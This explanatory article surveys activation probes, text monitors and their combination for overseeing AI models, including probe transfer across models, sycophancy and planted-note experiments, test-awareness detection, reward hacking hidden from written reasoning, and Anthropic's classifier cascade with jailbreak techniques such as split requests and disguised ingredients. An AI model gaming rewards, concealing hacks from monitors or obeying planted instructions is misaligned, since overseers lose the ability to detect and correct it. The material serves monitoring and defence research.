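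### The same probe on a different model

Developers make a successor by changing the base model's weights, but two models that different developers trained from scratch have no common origin. An invented example with two activations per token shows why this difference matters.

In model A, a harmful prompt has activations $(2,\ 0.5)$ and a harmless one has $(-2,\ 0.5)$. A probe with weights $(1,\ 0)$ gives them scores of 2 and −2. In model B, the same activations are rotated by 90°, so the prompts have activations $(-0.5,\ 2)$ and $(-0.5,\ -2)$. The same probe now gives both a score of −0.5, so its scores no longer separate them, although the two prompts are as far apart in model B as in model A.

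Real probes behave much the same way. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) trained probes for harmful responses on Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4. Each probe worked well on its own model, with an AUROC of about 0.97 or more, but the cosine between any two sets of weights was below 0.02. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the weights were about as unrelated as random ones. As the example shows, the models may still represent harm in the same way. Bakker and Louizos also ran ordinary probes from Llama-3.1-8B on Mistral-7B and vice versa. The probes did no better than guessing, even though the two models have the same number of layers and of activations per token.

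One solution is to learn a conversion between the two models, as in Duan's repair. In the example, turning model B's activations back by 90° makes the old probe work again. If the models use different numbers of activations, the conversion can also change the length of the list. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes this way from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. Averaged over eight datasets, the moved probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. But both models belong to the Pythia family and are tiny by current standards.

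*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false memories in AI agents, tested moving probes between newer models from different families. Probes moved with a pure rotation performed nearly as well as probes trained on the target model, which had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88. Matching the directions in which activations vary most worked poorly, probably because the attack signal is not among the largest sources of variation.

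### Coordinates that models share

Bakker and Louizos avoid learning a separate conversion for each pair of models. As described in the first section, they replace a prompt's activations with its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, or anchors:

$$r_i = \arccos\!\left(\frac{g \cdot a_i}{\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert a_i \rVert}\right)$$

Here $g$ joins the activations from all layers into one list, and $a_i$ is the same kind of list for anchor $i$. Rotating all of a model's activations together leaves the angles between them unchanged. In the invented example, the angle between the harmful and the harmless prompt is about 152° in both models. With 600 anchors, every model produces 600 numbers, whatever its size.

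The researchers used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for most tasks, and a separate group of four for mathematics. For each target model, they took the probe from another model that had done best on the remaining ones, so they needed no labels from the target. These are the average AUROCs:

| Task | Ordinary probe trained on the target | Anchor probe trained on the target | Anchor probe from another model |
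|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA with two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Using anchors alone reduces accuracy only slightly, and improves it for mathematics. Most of the loss comes from moving the probe to another model. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than these averages suggest, particularly for unsafe replies and TruthfulQA.

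Bakker and Louizos then tested model families that they had not used when choosing the probes. For unsafe replies to Toxic-chat prompts, the AUROC was 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B. For BeaverTails it was 0.792, 0.630 and 0.575, but these figures are very uncertain because at most 4.8% of the newer models' replies were unsafe, which is fewer than ten in a test set of 200.

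The clearest failure was in mathematics. On GPT-OSS, the transferred probes had an AUROC of about 0.52, close to chance, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself had about 0.785. GPT-OSS was the only model in that test that routes tokens through expert subnetworks, which may or may not explain the failure. Probes for trivia questions still worked when transferred to GPT-OSS.

A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters worked almost as well on one with 70 billion as a probe trained on the larger model did, with an AUROC of 0.948 compared with 0.960. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether a developer could build a misuse monitor on a small model and run it on a large one.

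Anchors also take more computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, so comparing one token with 600 anchors takes about 157 million operations. That is about 1% of the model's arithmetic and much less than most text monitors need, but roughly 19,000 times as much as a linear probe on one layer.

Some signals may need no conversion. A probability of 0.9 means the same thing in every model, unlike the 17th number in a list of activations. *The Model's Tell* (2026) trained probes on output probabilities to detect attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, then moved them without retraining between Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 109 billion parameters. The probes worked well for several pairs of models within a family and kept much of their accuracy for many pairs across families.

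An operator who moves a probe to a new model needs labelled examples from that model to test it, and with enough of them could train a new probe instead. Labels that describe the text can also be reused. Obeso and colleagues, for example, used one model's labelled text to train hallucination probes for other models. Moving a probe therefore makes most sense where the training text is confidential, or where the labels depend on what the new model does, such as whether it solves a problem correctly.

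### What to check in a cross-model claim

- **How many model families did the developers test?** Several sizes of Qwen are weaker evidence than one model each from several developers. Bakker and Louizos's probes for unsafe replies did much better within the original group of models than on Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS.
- **How large were the models?** GAVEL's covered 4 to 8 billion parameters and Duan's 2 to 7 billion, while the model behind the Iris Cyber Probe has 501 billion. Wu and Wei's results suggest that larger models are easier to probe, but they concern retraining and not moved or outdated probes.
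- **What did the developers choose again for each model?** They may have kept the training text, the rules, the weights, the layer or the threshold, and each is a different claim. If they used labelled data from the new model to pick the layer, the probe did not move without labels. A new server also needs a check that the probe reads the right activations.
- **Do the results include a fixed false-positive rate?** If so, it matters when the developers set the threshold. "Recall at 1%" usually means that they set it again on the new model. An operator who plans to keep the old threshold needs to know both the recall and the false-positive rate at that threshold, measured on the new model.

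## Do internal signals reveal anything the text does not?

Most of the harms covered so far leave evidence in the text, such as a prompt that asks for malware. Other failures may leave none. A model might agree with a user only because the user hinted at an answer, or behave well only because a scenario looks like a safety test, without mentioning the reason in its output.

Many researchers hope that activations contain what the text leaves out. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that text-only monitors cannot detect knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why this problem has become more urgent at Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and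 OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sceptics point out that a model computes its activations from the text, so an internal monitor may use the model's own features to detect little more than what the text already shows. Such a monitor could be accurate and use little compute, yet still miss everything the model doesn't write down. A high AUROC can't show whether a monitor detects more than the text reveals, because a good text-only monitor would have one too.

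### Would the answer have changed without the hint?

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this question on behaviour that a transcript doesn't show. Their first task concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They gave a model forum posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model answered A for yes or B for no, with its written reasoning switched off. It answered each post twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint about the user's own opinion.

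Let $q_c$ be the answer without the hint, $q$ the answer with it, and $q^*$ the answer that the hint favours. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, so that $q = q^*$, and labelled them

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_c \neq q^* \\ 0 & \text{if } q_c = q^* \end{cases}$$

Every remaining transcript contains a hint followed by an answer that agrees with it. The monitor has to detect whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. In 19% to 30% of the test cases, depending on the model, the answer would have been different.

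In the second task, an agent reviews proposed changes to software. Its instructions are to reject a change unless the case for it is clear. The tool that fetches the change also returns a planted note containing a claim that a human has already approved the code and an instruction to accept it. The monitor has to identify which of the accepted changes the agent would have rejected without the note.

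Oldfield and colleagues ran the first task on four models, two Qwen3 and two Gemma-4. They ran the second task only on the smaller model of each pair, because the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly everything, which left no mixture of labels to learn from.

The monitor is a set of small LoRA adapters that switch on only after the conversation ends. The researchers append a question, such as whether the answer would have changed without the hint, and train the adapters to produce "Yes" or "No". The adapters can use the model's stored computation for every earlier token, so the monitor is more flexible than a linear probe on one layer, but it takes more compute to run.

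Before the main test, the researchers checked that this kind of monitor can detect information that is not in the text. They added a random list of numbers to Qwen3-14B's activations, sometimes with every sign reversed, and successfully trained the monitor to distinguish the two versions.

They then trained further monitors on three altered versions of each conversation. The target was always the label from the original run.

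- **Paraphrased:** another model, gpt-5.4-nano, reworded the post. In the agent task, the researchers reworded the instructions and changed the format of the tool's output, but left the code alone.
- **Serialized:** the words stayed the same, but the whole exchange went into a single user message, with tags to mark who had written what.
- **System prompted:** the words and the turns stayed the same, but a notice at the top explained that this was a replay of an earlier conversation.

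In each version, the model processes the altered conversation afresh. The monitor therefore never sees the activations that led to the answer. These are the average AUROCs over five training runs:

| Monitor | Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | Sycophancy, Qwen3-32B | Sycophancy, Gemma-4-12B | Sycophancy, Gemma-4-31B | Planted note, Qwen3-14B | Planted note, Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
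| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| System prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The original activations scored higher than the best of the three controls in every column, but only by 0.004 to 0.014. For sycophancy on Gemma-4-12B, the difference was not distinguishable from zero. The other differences passed the researchers' significance test. That test may be somewhat lenient, because the five runs used reshuffles of the same pool of examples and so were not fully independent.

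The original activations sometimes had a larger advantage when the threshold was fixed. Oldfield and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. For sycophancy on Qwen3-32B, the F1 score was 0.86 with the original activations and 0.82 with the best control. In the agent task, the scores differed by about 0.01 on one model and were the same on the other.

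### One number from the original run

The logit margin needs no trained monitor. Here it is the logarithm of the other answer's probability minus the logarithm of the hinted answer's probability. If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45, the score is −0.20. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is −4.60. A score near zero suggests that the hint may have tipped a close decision, while a very negative score suggests that the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

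The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 for sycophancy. It shows how close the decision was, which the transcript does not, because the transcript contains only the letter A or B. A customer whose provider returns token probabilities could calculate the margin without access to the model's inner layers.

The margin was much less dependable in the agent task. On Qwen3-14B it was barely better than guessing. On Gemma-4-12B it scored higher on average than the monitor with the original activations, but the difference was inconclusive, and this comparison had less than half as many examples as the others. A strong instruction in the planted note could make a model very confident in an answer it would not otherwise give, and the margin would then no longer be a useful signal.

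Asking the model directly whether the hint had changed its answer worked worst. Even when given the original conversation, an untrained model could not reliably tell. On tasks like these, an operator is unlikely to learn much about hidden influences by asking a follow-up question.

### Cases where the wording matters

Oldfield and colleagues also looked at posts for which the neutral prompt produced different answers in the original wording and the paraphrase. These made up 13% to 17% of the sycophancy test cases. The model's opinion of such a post is evidently easy to change, so a monitor can't do well on these posts just by learning which kinds of behaviour the model tends to condemn.

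Every method did worse on these posts than on the rest, and the margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower. The monitors with the original activations had the highest average on all four models, often by more than in the full test, and the agent task showed a similar pattern. A plausible reason is that changing the format or adding a notice can itself change a fragile decision. The model may then form a different opinion on the second reading, and only the original activations record the first opinion, which is the one that mattered. The researchers don't claim to have established the cause, and each test set had only 126 to 172 of these sycophancy cases.

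In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, the monitor read only the run with the neutral prompt, which contained no hint, and predicted whether a particular hint would have changed the answer. The original activations helped here too, so the monitor was not just detecting the model's reaction to a hint.

### The same model reading twice

All three controls still read activations from the model under study, so none of them is a text monitor. That model probably forms much the same judgment of a post each time it processes the post. This judgment is most of what the monitor needs, because a hint to condemn the author changes nothing if Qwen3-14B would condemn the author anyway. A different model given the same transcript would have to predict how Qwen3-14B would have answered without the hint.

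The study therefore shows that an operator can recover most of the signal by running saved text through the same model again. This matters when choosing whether to store text or activations, since text takes up far less space. It matters less for live monitoring, where the original activations are already available and rerunning the text would take extra compute. The study does not show how well an outside reader could recover the signal from the text.

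Oldfield and colleagues review several earlier studies, which had mixed results. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) found that some models can explain their own activations better than other models can explain them. But Millicent Li and colleagues (2026) found that a model given only the text did as well on tests of factual recall as tools that put activations into words. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations of a model's behaviour helped to predict how an answer would change, and found that methods with access to activations had no advantage.

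Ashuach and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. The probes kept much of their accuracy when the model's input was a description of the nouns and entities in the question instead of the question itself. They may have learned which subjects the model handles well, which a person could roughly list. Yet where two models differed in which questions they got right, a probe's results could depend on which model's activations it used. As with the fragile forum posts, averaging over all questions can obscure the cases in which access to a particular model helps.

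All of this concerns fairly short tasks. In the study by Oldfield and colleagues, the model chose one of two tokens without reasoning first. An agent that works for hours and gradually departs from its instructions has no single decision whose margin one could measure. It also produces far more text, which might help a text monitor or make the important part harder to find.

### When the written reasoning looks harmless

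Models that write out their reasoning give a text monitor more evidence, but that reasoning can be misleading. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful.

Researchers compared their probes with three language models that read the written reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be harmful. For each of the seven monitored models, the best of these text judges had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88. Probes that were trained on examples of each model's own behaviour and took the maximum score over tokens reached 0.93 to 0.97.

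The gap is large, but only the probes were trained for the task, as in the Iris comparison. The probes also read activations from the user's prompt, while the judges worked from the reasoning. A harmful request makes a harmful answer more likely, even when the reasoning looks innocent, and a text monitor could read that request too.

Another experiment by Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggests that topic accounts for much of the signal. The researchers trained probes on existing labelled texts, placed in a template that asked whether the text was harmful, so the probes learned nothing directly about how the model behaves. On the five Llama and Qwen models, these probes still scored within about 0.03 of probes trained on the model's own answers, although they fell 0.10 to 0.12 short on the two Gemma models. The researchers take this as evidence that the probes had learned the concept of harmfulness.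 Existing texts could therefore provide cheap training data, but a probe that recognises harmful material is not necessarily detecting a model's decision to produce it.

The probes responded to more than the prompt: when the model was about to answer safely, their average score fell clearly once the reasoning began. In the misleading cases, where safe-looking reasoning led to a harmful answer, the probes caught roughly 40% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The activations therefore gave some warning where the reasoning gave none, but the probes missed more than half of the cases in which an internal monitor would be most valuable.

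### Turning activations into text

A probe tests for one property that someone chose in advance. Researchers have also built tools that describe an activation in ordinary language, hoping to find things nobody thought to test for.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model for this. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation $h$ and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the original numbers, producing an estimate $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

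$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstruction loses a substantial part of each activation.

The method needs no labels for what an activation means. Because an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, the researchers first trained it on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This teaches the verbalizer to guess what a passage was about, and only later training pushes it towards describing whatever else the activation contains.

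One investigation gives good evidence that internal signals can reveal things the text does not. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, descriptions of the model's internal signals repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, and across five conversations they mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began writing it. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The faulty data independently confirmed the descriptions, and a reader with only the English prompt would have had little reason to look for it.

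The researchers could also test a description of the model's activations by editing it. Given the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the model appeared to have chosen "rabbit" as a rhyme before starting the second line. The researchers edited the description to fit "mouse", turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half of the time, so the activation had some influence on what the model wrote next. But the same description also quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

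A description of a passage about a dynasty might name the wrong king. Such errors are common enough that the researchers look for recurring themes rather than rely on single statements, because statements that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. False statements about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than false quotations, which can easily be checked against the text.

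### Does the model recognise a test?

Claims about a model's beliefs are the hardest to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude treats some situations as tests without saying so in its text. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, these signs appeared 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. They also appeared on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

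Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify these figures directly, because nobody can observe what the model believes. They checked that the figures moved in the expected direction. Signs of test awareness were more common on tests than in real use, and became less common when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic. They conclude that the method can identify awareness that the model does not express.

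That conclusion may be right, but the same results could come from the verbalizer. It starts as a copy of the model and can often reconstruct the gist of a scenario from the activation, so the verbalizer, rather than the model, might be detecting that the scenario looks artificial. A realistic rewrite would then lower the figure as well, because it would leave fewer signs of artificiality for the verbalizer to detect. To separate the two explanations, one could give a similar model only the transcript and see whether it picks out the same cases. One could also change the activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as a belief about testing would predict, as the researchers did for the rhyme.

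An audit of a deliberately misaligned model is easier to score, because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive, which showed up in dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An automated auditor had to discover the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the verbalizer and in less than 3% without it, even with other tools for reading activations. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, so it can do little more than suggest where to look. Anthropic describes this auditing game as a toy model of misalignment.

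The compute required is another obstacle, because the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 20,000-token conversation would mean generating 6 million tokens with a copy of the full model. In May 2026, Anthropic considered this impractical for long transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training.

Tools that use less compute give a less detailed reading. The Jacobian lens turns a layer's activations into words by a fixed linear calculation, without using a second model to describe them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of activations whose readings are mostly noise. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They present the work as an early result.

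In December, Lindsey wrote that one focus of Anthropic's interpretability team was monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words, and that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Tools that write descriptions seem better suited, for now, to investigation than to automatic blocking, because the descriptions can contain false details and statements about beliefs are hard to check. A misleading description wastes some of an investigator's time, but it could do more damage if a system acted on it automatically.

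### From a signal to an intention

Suppose a developer wants a probe to detect when a coding agent cheats, for example by tampering with the tests that grade its work. In an invented test set, all 100 dishonest runs involve files of tests, and so do 200 of the 1,000 honest ones. A probe that detects nothing except the presence of such files gives a high score to every dishonest run and to a fifth of the honest ones. Its AUROC is

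$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$$

Among runs that involve test files, that detector has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. It would flag an engineer's ordinary request to repair a broken test, yet overall it would look like a fairly good cheating detector.

A developer can check whether a monitor detects conduct or only topic by comparing cases that share a topic and differ only in conduct. The paired texts that Wu and Wei used to compare 20 models allow this check for simple labels. The sycophancy task allows it for behaviour, because every transcript contains a hint and an answer that agrees with it. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.97 on that task must therefore be detecting more than the presence of a hint.

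Even then, the label shows only that the hint changed the answer, not what the model intended. The model may say whatever pleases the user, or it may treat the user's opinion as evidence about a hard moral question, as a thoughtful person might. Similarly, an agent that accepts a change because the planted note mentions human approval may simply have been too trusting. A monitor can detect the influence of a hint or note without identifying the reason for it.

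True labels are even scarcer for serious misconduct. Developers can't collect thousands of confirmed cases in which a deployed model secretly worked against its users, so they build substitutes, such as the sleeper agents with planted behaviour or the model that favours chocolate. A signal that is easy to find in a substitute may be weak or absent in a model whose bad behaviour arose by accident.

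The alternative is to have a language model read transcripts and label the misconduct it finds, but the labels will miss misconduct that the text doesn't reveal. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 runs and the labelling model detects 70 of them. The other 30 are labelled honest. A probe that detected all 100 would appear to have raised 30 false alarms, and further training on those labels would teach it to ignore the cases that the text doesn't reveal. Since probes and text classifiers often catch different cases, someone needs to investigate each disagreement before counting it as an error, for example by rerunning the task with the temptation removed, as in the hint experiment, or by checking files and logs that the labelling model wasn't given.

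A probe is also limited to the behaviour in its training data. There is no particular reason to expect one trained on requests for cyberattacks to react when an agent hides a mistake from its user. A verbalizer is less restricted, so it is better suited to discovering a new problem, and a developer could then train a probe that uses little compute to watch for it. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that the systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which used the first probes to enter production, address misuse by people but not misconduct by the model itself. Nobody has yet established that internal monitors remain reliable when someone tries to defeat them, or when training rewards a model for avoiding them.

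## When should internal monitors and text monitors be combined?

Training can make text monitors less reliable too. Many of them read a model's written reasoning, so they depend on that reasoning matching what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that made the two match less closely. The run penalised reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it properly. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

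Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

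A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned, and no others, would have had a recall of 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end. Someone counting suspicious words would have thought the model was cheating much less by the end. If hacks rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A text monitor that also reads the model's code and commands could still catch some of these unmentioned hacks.

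Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But a model may be able to control its reasoning even without such a penalty. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet.

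Internal monitors might help with silent hacks. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it in real time. Goodfire has a commercial interest in that result, but it makes sense to want a monitor that doesn't depend on the model's own account of its work.

### What each kind does better

| | Internal monitor | Text monitor |
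|---|---|---|
| Cost | Far below 1% of the model's arithmetic for most probes; about 4% for a retrained layer | Roughly its size divided by the model's size, if it reads everything once |
| Delay | Scores each token as the model produces it, though copying and waiting take time | Needs its own pass over every token it checks |
| Access needed | Activations, and so control of the serving engine | Text only |
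| Portability | Needs at least a new threshold after many updates, and usually a new probe for a different model | Works with any model, though the operator should still check the threshold |
| Independence from the monitored model | Low | High if it comes from another model family, lower if it is a copy of the monitored model |
| Explaining an alarm | A score, and the tokens where it rose | Can name the rule and quote the passage |
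| Changing the policy | New labels and new training | New instructions if the operator prompts it; new training if the operator fine-tunes it |

A monitor's independence from the model matters because one failure can affect both, as when fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe reads. A text monitor from another developer avoids that problem, but it could still share blind spots with the model if both learned from similar data.

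An explanation is useful when a person has to act on the alarm. Someone reviewing a suspended account needs to know which rule the user broke, and can't learn that from a probe score of 0.97. A text monitor's explanation can be wrong, but the reviewer can check it against the conversation.

An operator could use a text monitor first and a probe later, because a text monitor's policy is quicker to change. When a new kind of misuse appears, the operator can describe it in the text monitor's instructions the same day. Once people have checked the monitor's verdicts, the operator can use them as labels to train a probe that takes over most of the monitoring. *Constitutional Classifiers++* did something similar with an existing policy, training its probe on scores from a text classifier.

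### The arithmetic of a cascade

Monitors are usually combined in a cascade, in which a monitor that takes little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues cite an early example, a 2001 paper by Viola and Jones that used a cascade to find faces in images.

Let $c_1$ be the cost of the cheap monitor and $c_2$ the cost of running the expensive one on all traffic, both as shares of the model's own compute. If the cheap monitor passes on a share $p$ of the traffic, then

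$$\text{cost} = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

If a text classifier uses 25% as much compute as the model and a probe sends it 5% of the traffic, the classifier adds 1.25% to the model's compute. The probe itself adds a negligible amount by comparison. The formula assumes that the flagged cases are of average length. If the probe mostly flags long agent sessions, the overhead is higher, and an attacker can raise it further by sending many suspicious requests.

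False alarms fall for the same reason. If the probe flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the classifier wrongly confirms 1% of those, the cascade flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, or 500 per million, compared with 50,000 per million for the probe alone.

Recall falls as well. If $R_1$ is the share of harmful cases that the cheap monitor passes on, and $R_2$ is the share of those that the expensive one confirms,

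$$\text{recall} = R_1 \times R_2$$

If the probe catches 95% of harmful cases and the text monitor catches 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches 85.5%. The text monitor can't recover the 5% that the probe missed, because it never reads them. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. A cascade that used this probe and passed on only 1% of harmless traffic could catch at most 43% of high-stakes cases, however good its text monitor. To catch more, the operator would have to lower the probe's threshold and pay for more checks by the text monitor.

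This kind of cascade can catch slightly fewer harmful cases when its monitors miss different ones, because a case has to trigger both monitors to be caught. Suppose the probe misses 5% of all harmful cases and the classifier would miss 10% if it read everything. The cascade catches 90% if the classifier's misses include all of the probe's, but 85% if the two miss entirely different cases. To benefit from monitors that miss different cases, the operator has to let a strong score from one outweigh a weak score from the other.

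### Anthropic's production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes a system that combines internal and text monitors. The system replaced Anthropic's first pair of Constitutional Classifiers, in which the classifier for replies had no access to the prompt.

Attackers exploited this separation. Some split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, such as functions in a computer program, and asked the model to put them together. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical ingredients "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the prompt. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but 32.3% under one attack of this type and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers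 because it suggested that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

The researchers replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the reply, taking the reply in batches of tokens as it appears. It caught more attacks but used 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they put a text classifier in front of a newer version of the exchange classifier, which was about three times as large. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe.

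The researchers tested each system by paying people to attack it. The attackers looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

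| System | Compute, first row = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

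The cost formula explains the saving between the last two rows. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the small one cost a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The total was therefore $1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43$ times the cost of running the large one on everything, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of it. The probe costs almost nothing and passed on 5.5% of the traffic, for a total of about 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reported saving.

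The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The probe accounts for only part of that reduction, because a newer text classifier and more efficient software cut compute by a factor of three on their own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would have a compute overhead of roughly 1% if it ran on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. On a model that needs less compute, the same text classifier would take up a larger share.

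### Combining the two scores

When the probe passes on an exchange, the text classifier's verdict doesn't replace the probe's. The system combines their logits:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Four invented exchanges show the effect. In this example, the system flags exchanges with a combined score above 0, and the probe forwards those it scores above −2.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Combined | Result |
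|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | +3 | −1 | +1.20 | Flagged |
| B, harmful | −1 | +3 | +0.80 | Flagged |
| C, harmless | +1.5 | −3 | −0.53 | Not flagged |
| D, harmful | −3 | (+6) | (+1.05) | Missed |

With a threshold of 0, the probe alone would miss B and wrongly flag C, while the classifier alone would miss A. Their combined score gets all three right. It would also flag D, but the system never computes it for D because the probe's score is too low to trigger the classifier.

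Combining two monitors works in practice only if they make different mistakes. The researchers checked this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, with every monitor set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On its own, the probe let through fewer attacks than the small text classifier and almost as few as the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the larger classifier together did much better than either alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly.

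The researchers also compared how the monitors ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious. The probe and the larger text classifier agreed with each other less than the two text classifiers did. The researchers concluded that the probe appears to use signals that complement those of the text classifiers, even though all three learned from the same kind of data.

Another possible explanation is that the text classifiers are both fine-tuned Anthropic language models, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. A text classifier with a very different design might also have complemented them, but the researchers didn't test one. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for combining different kinds of monitor than for the idea that activations contain information the text lacks. The researchers also chose the weights that worked best on the test attacks, which slightly inflates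 the results for every combination, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. If it could refuse requests by itself, students and researchers would notice the mistaken refusals. In the cascade, most of its false alarms only trigger a check.

### What happened on live traffic

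In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries. If the system had refused every query that the probe passed on as suspicious, it would have refused 5.5%.

Anthropic describes this refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its original system. The table shows, however, that the cascade of two text classifiers refused only 0.036% of traffic. Replacing the small text classifier with a probe saved a lot of compute, but the system refused somewhat more traffic.

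The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. One found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, but nobody found a universal jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The rate of vulnerabilities was 0.005 per thousand attempts, the lowest of the four systems.

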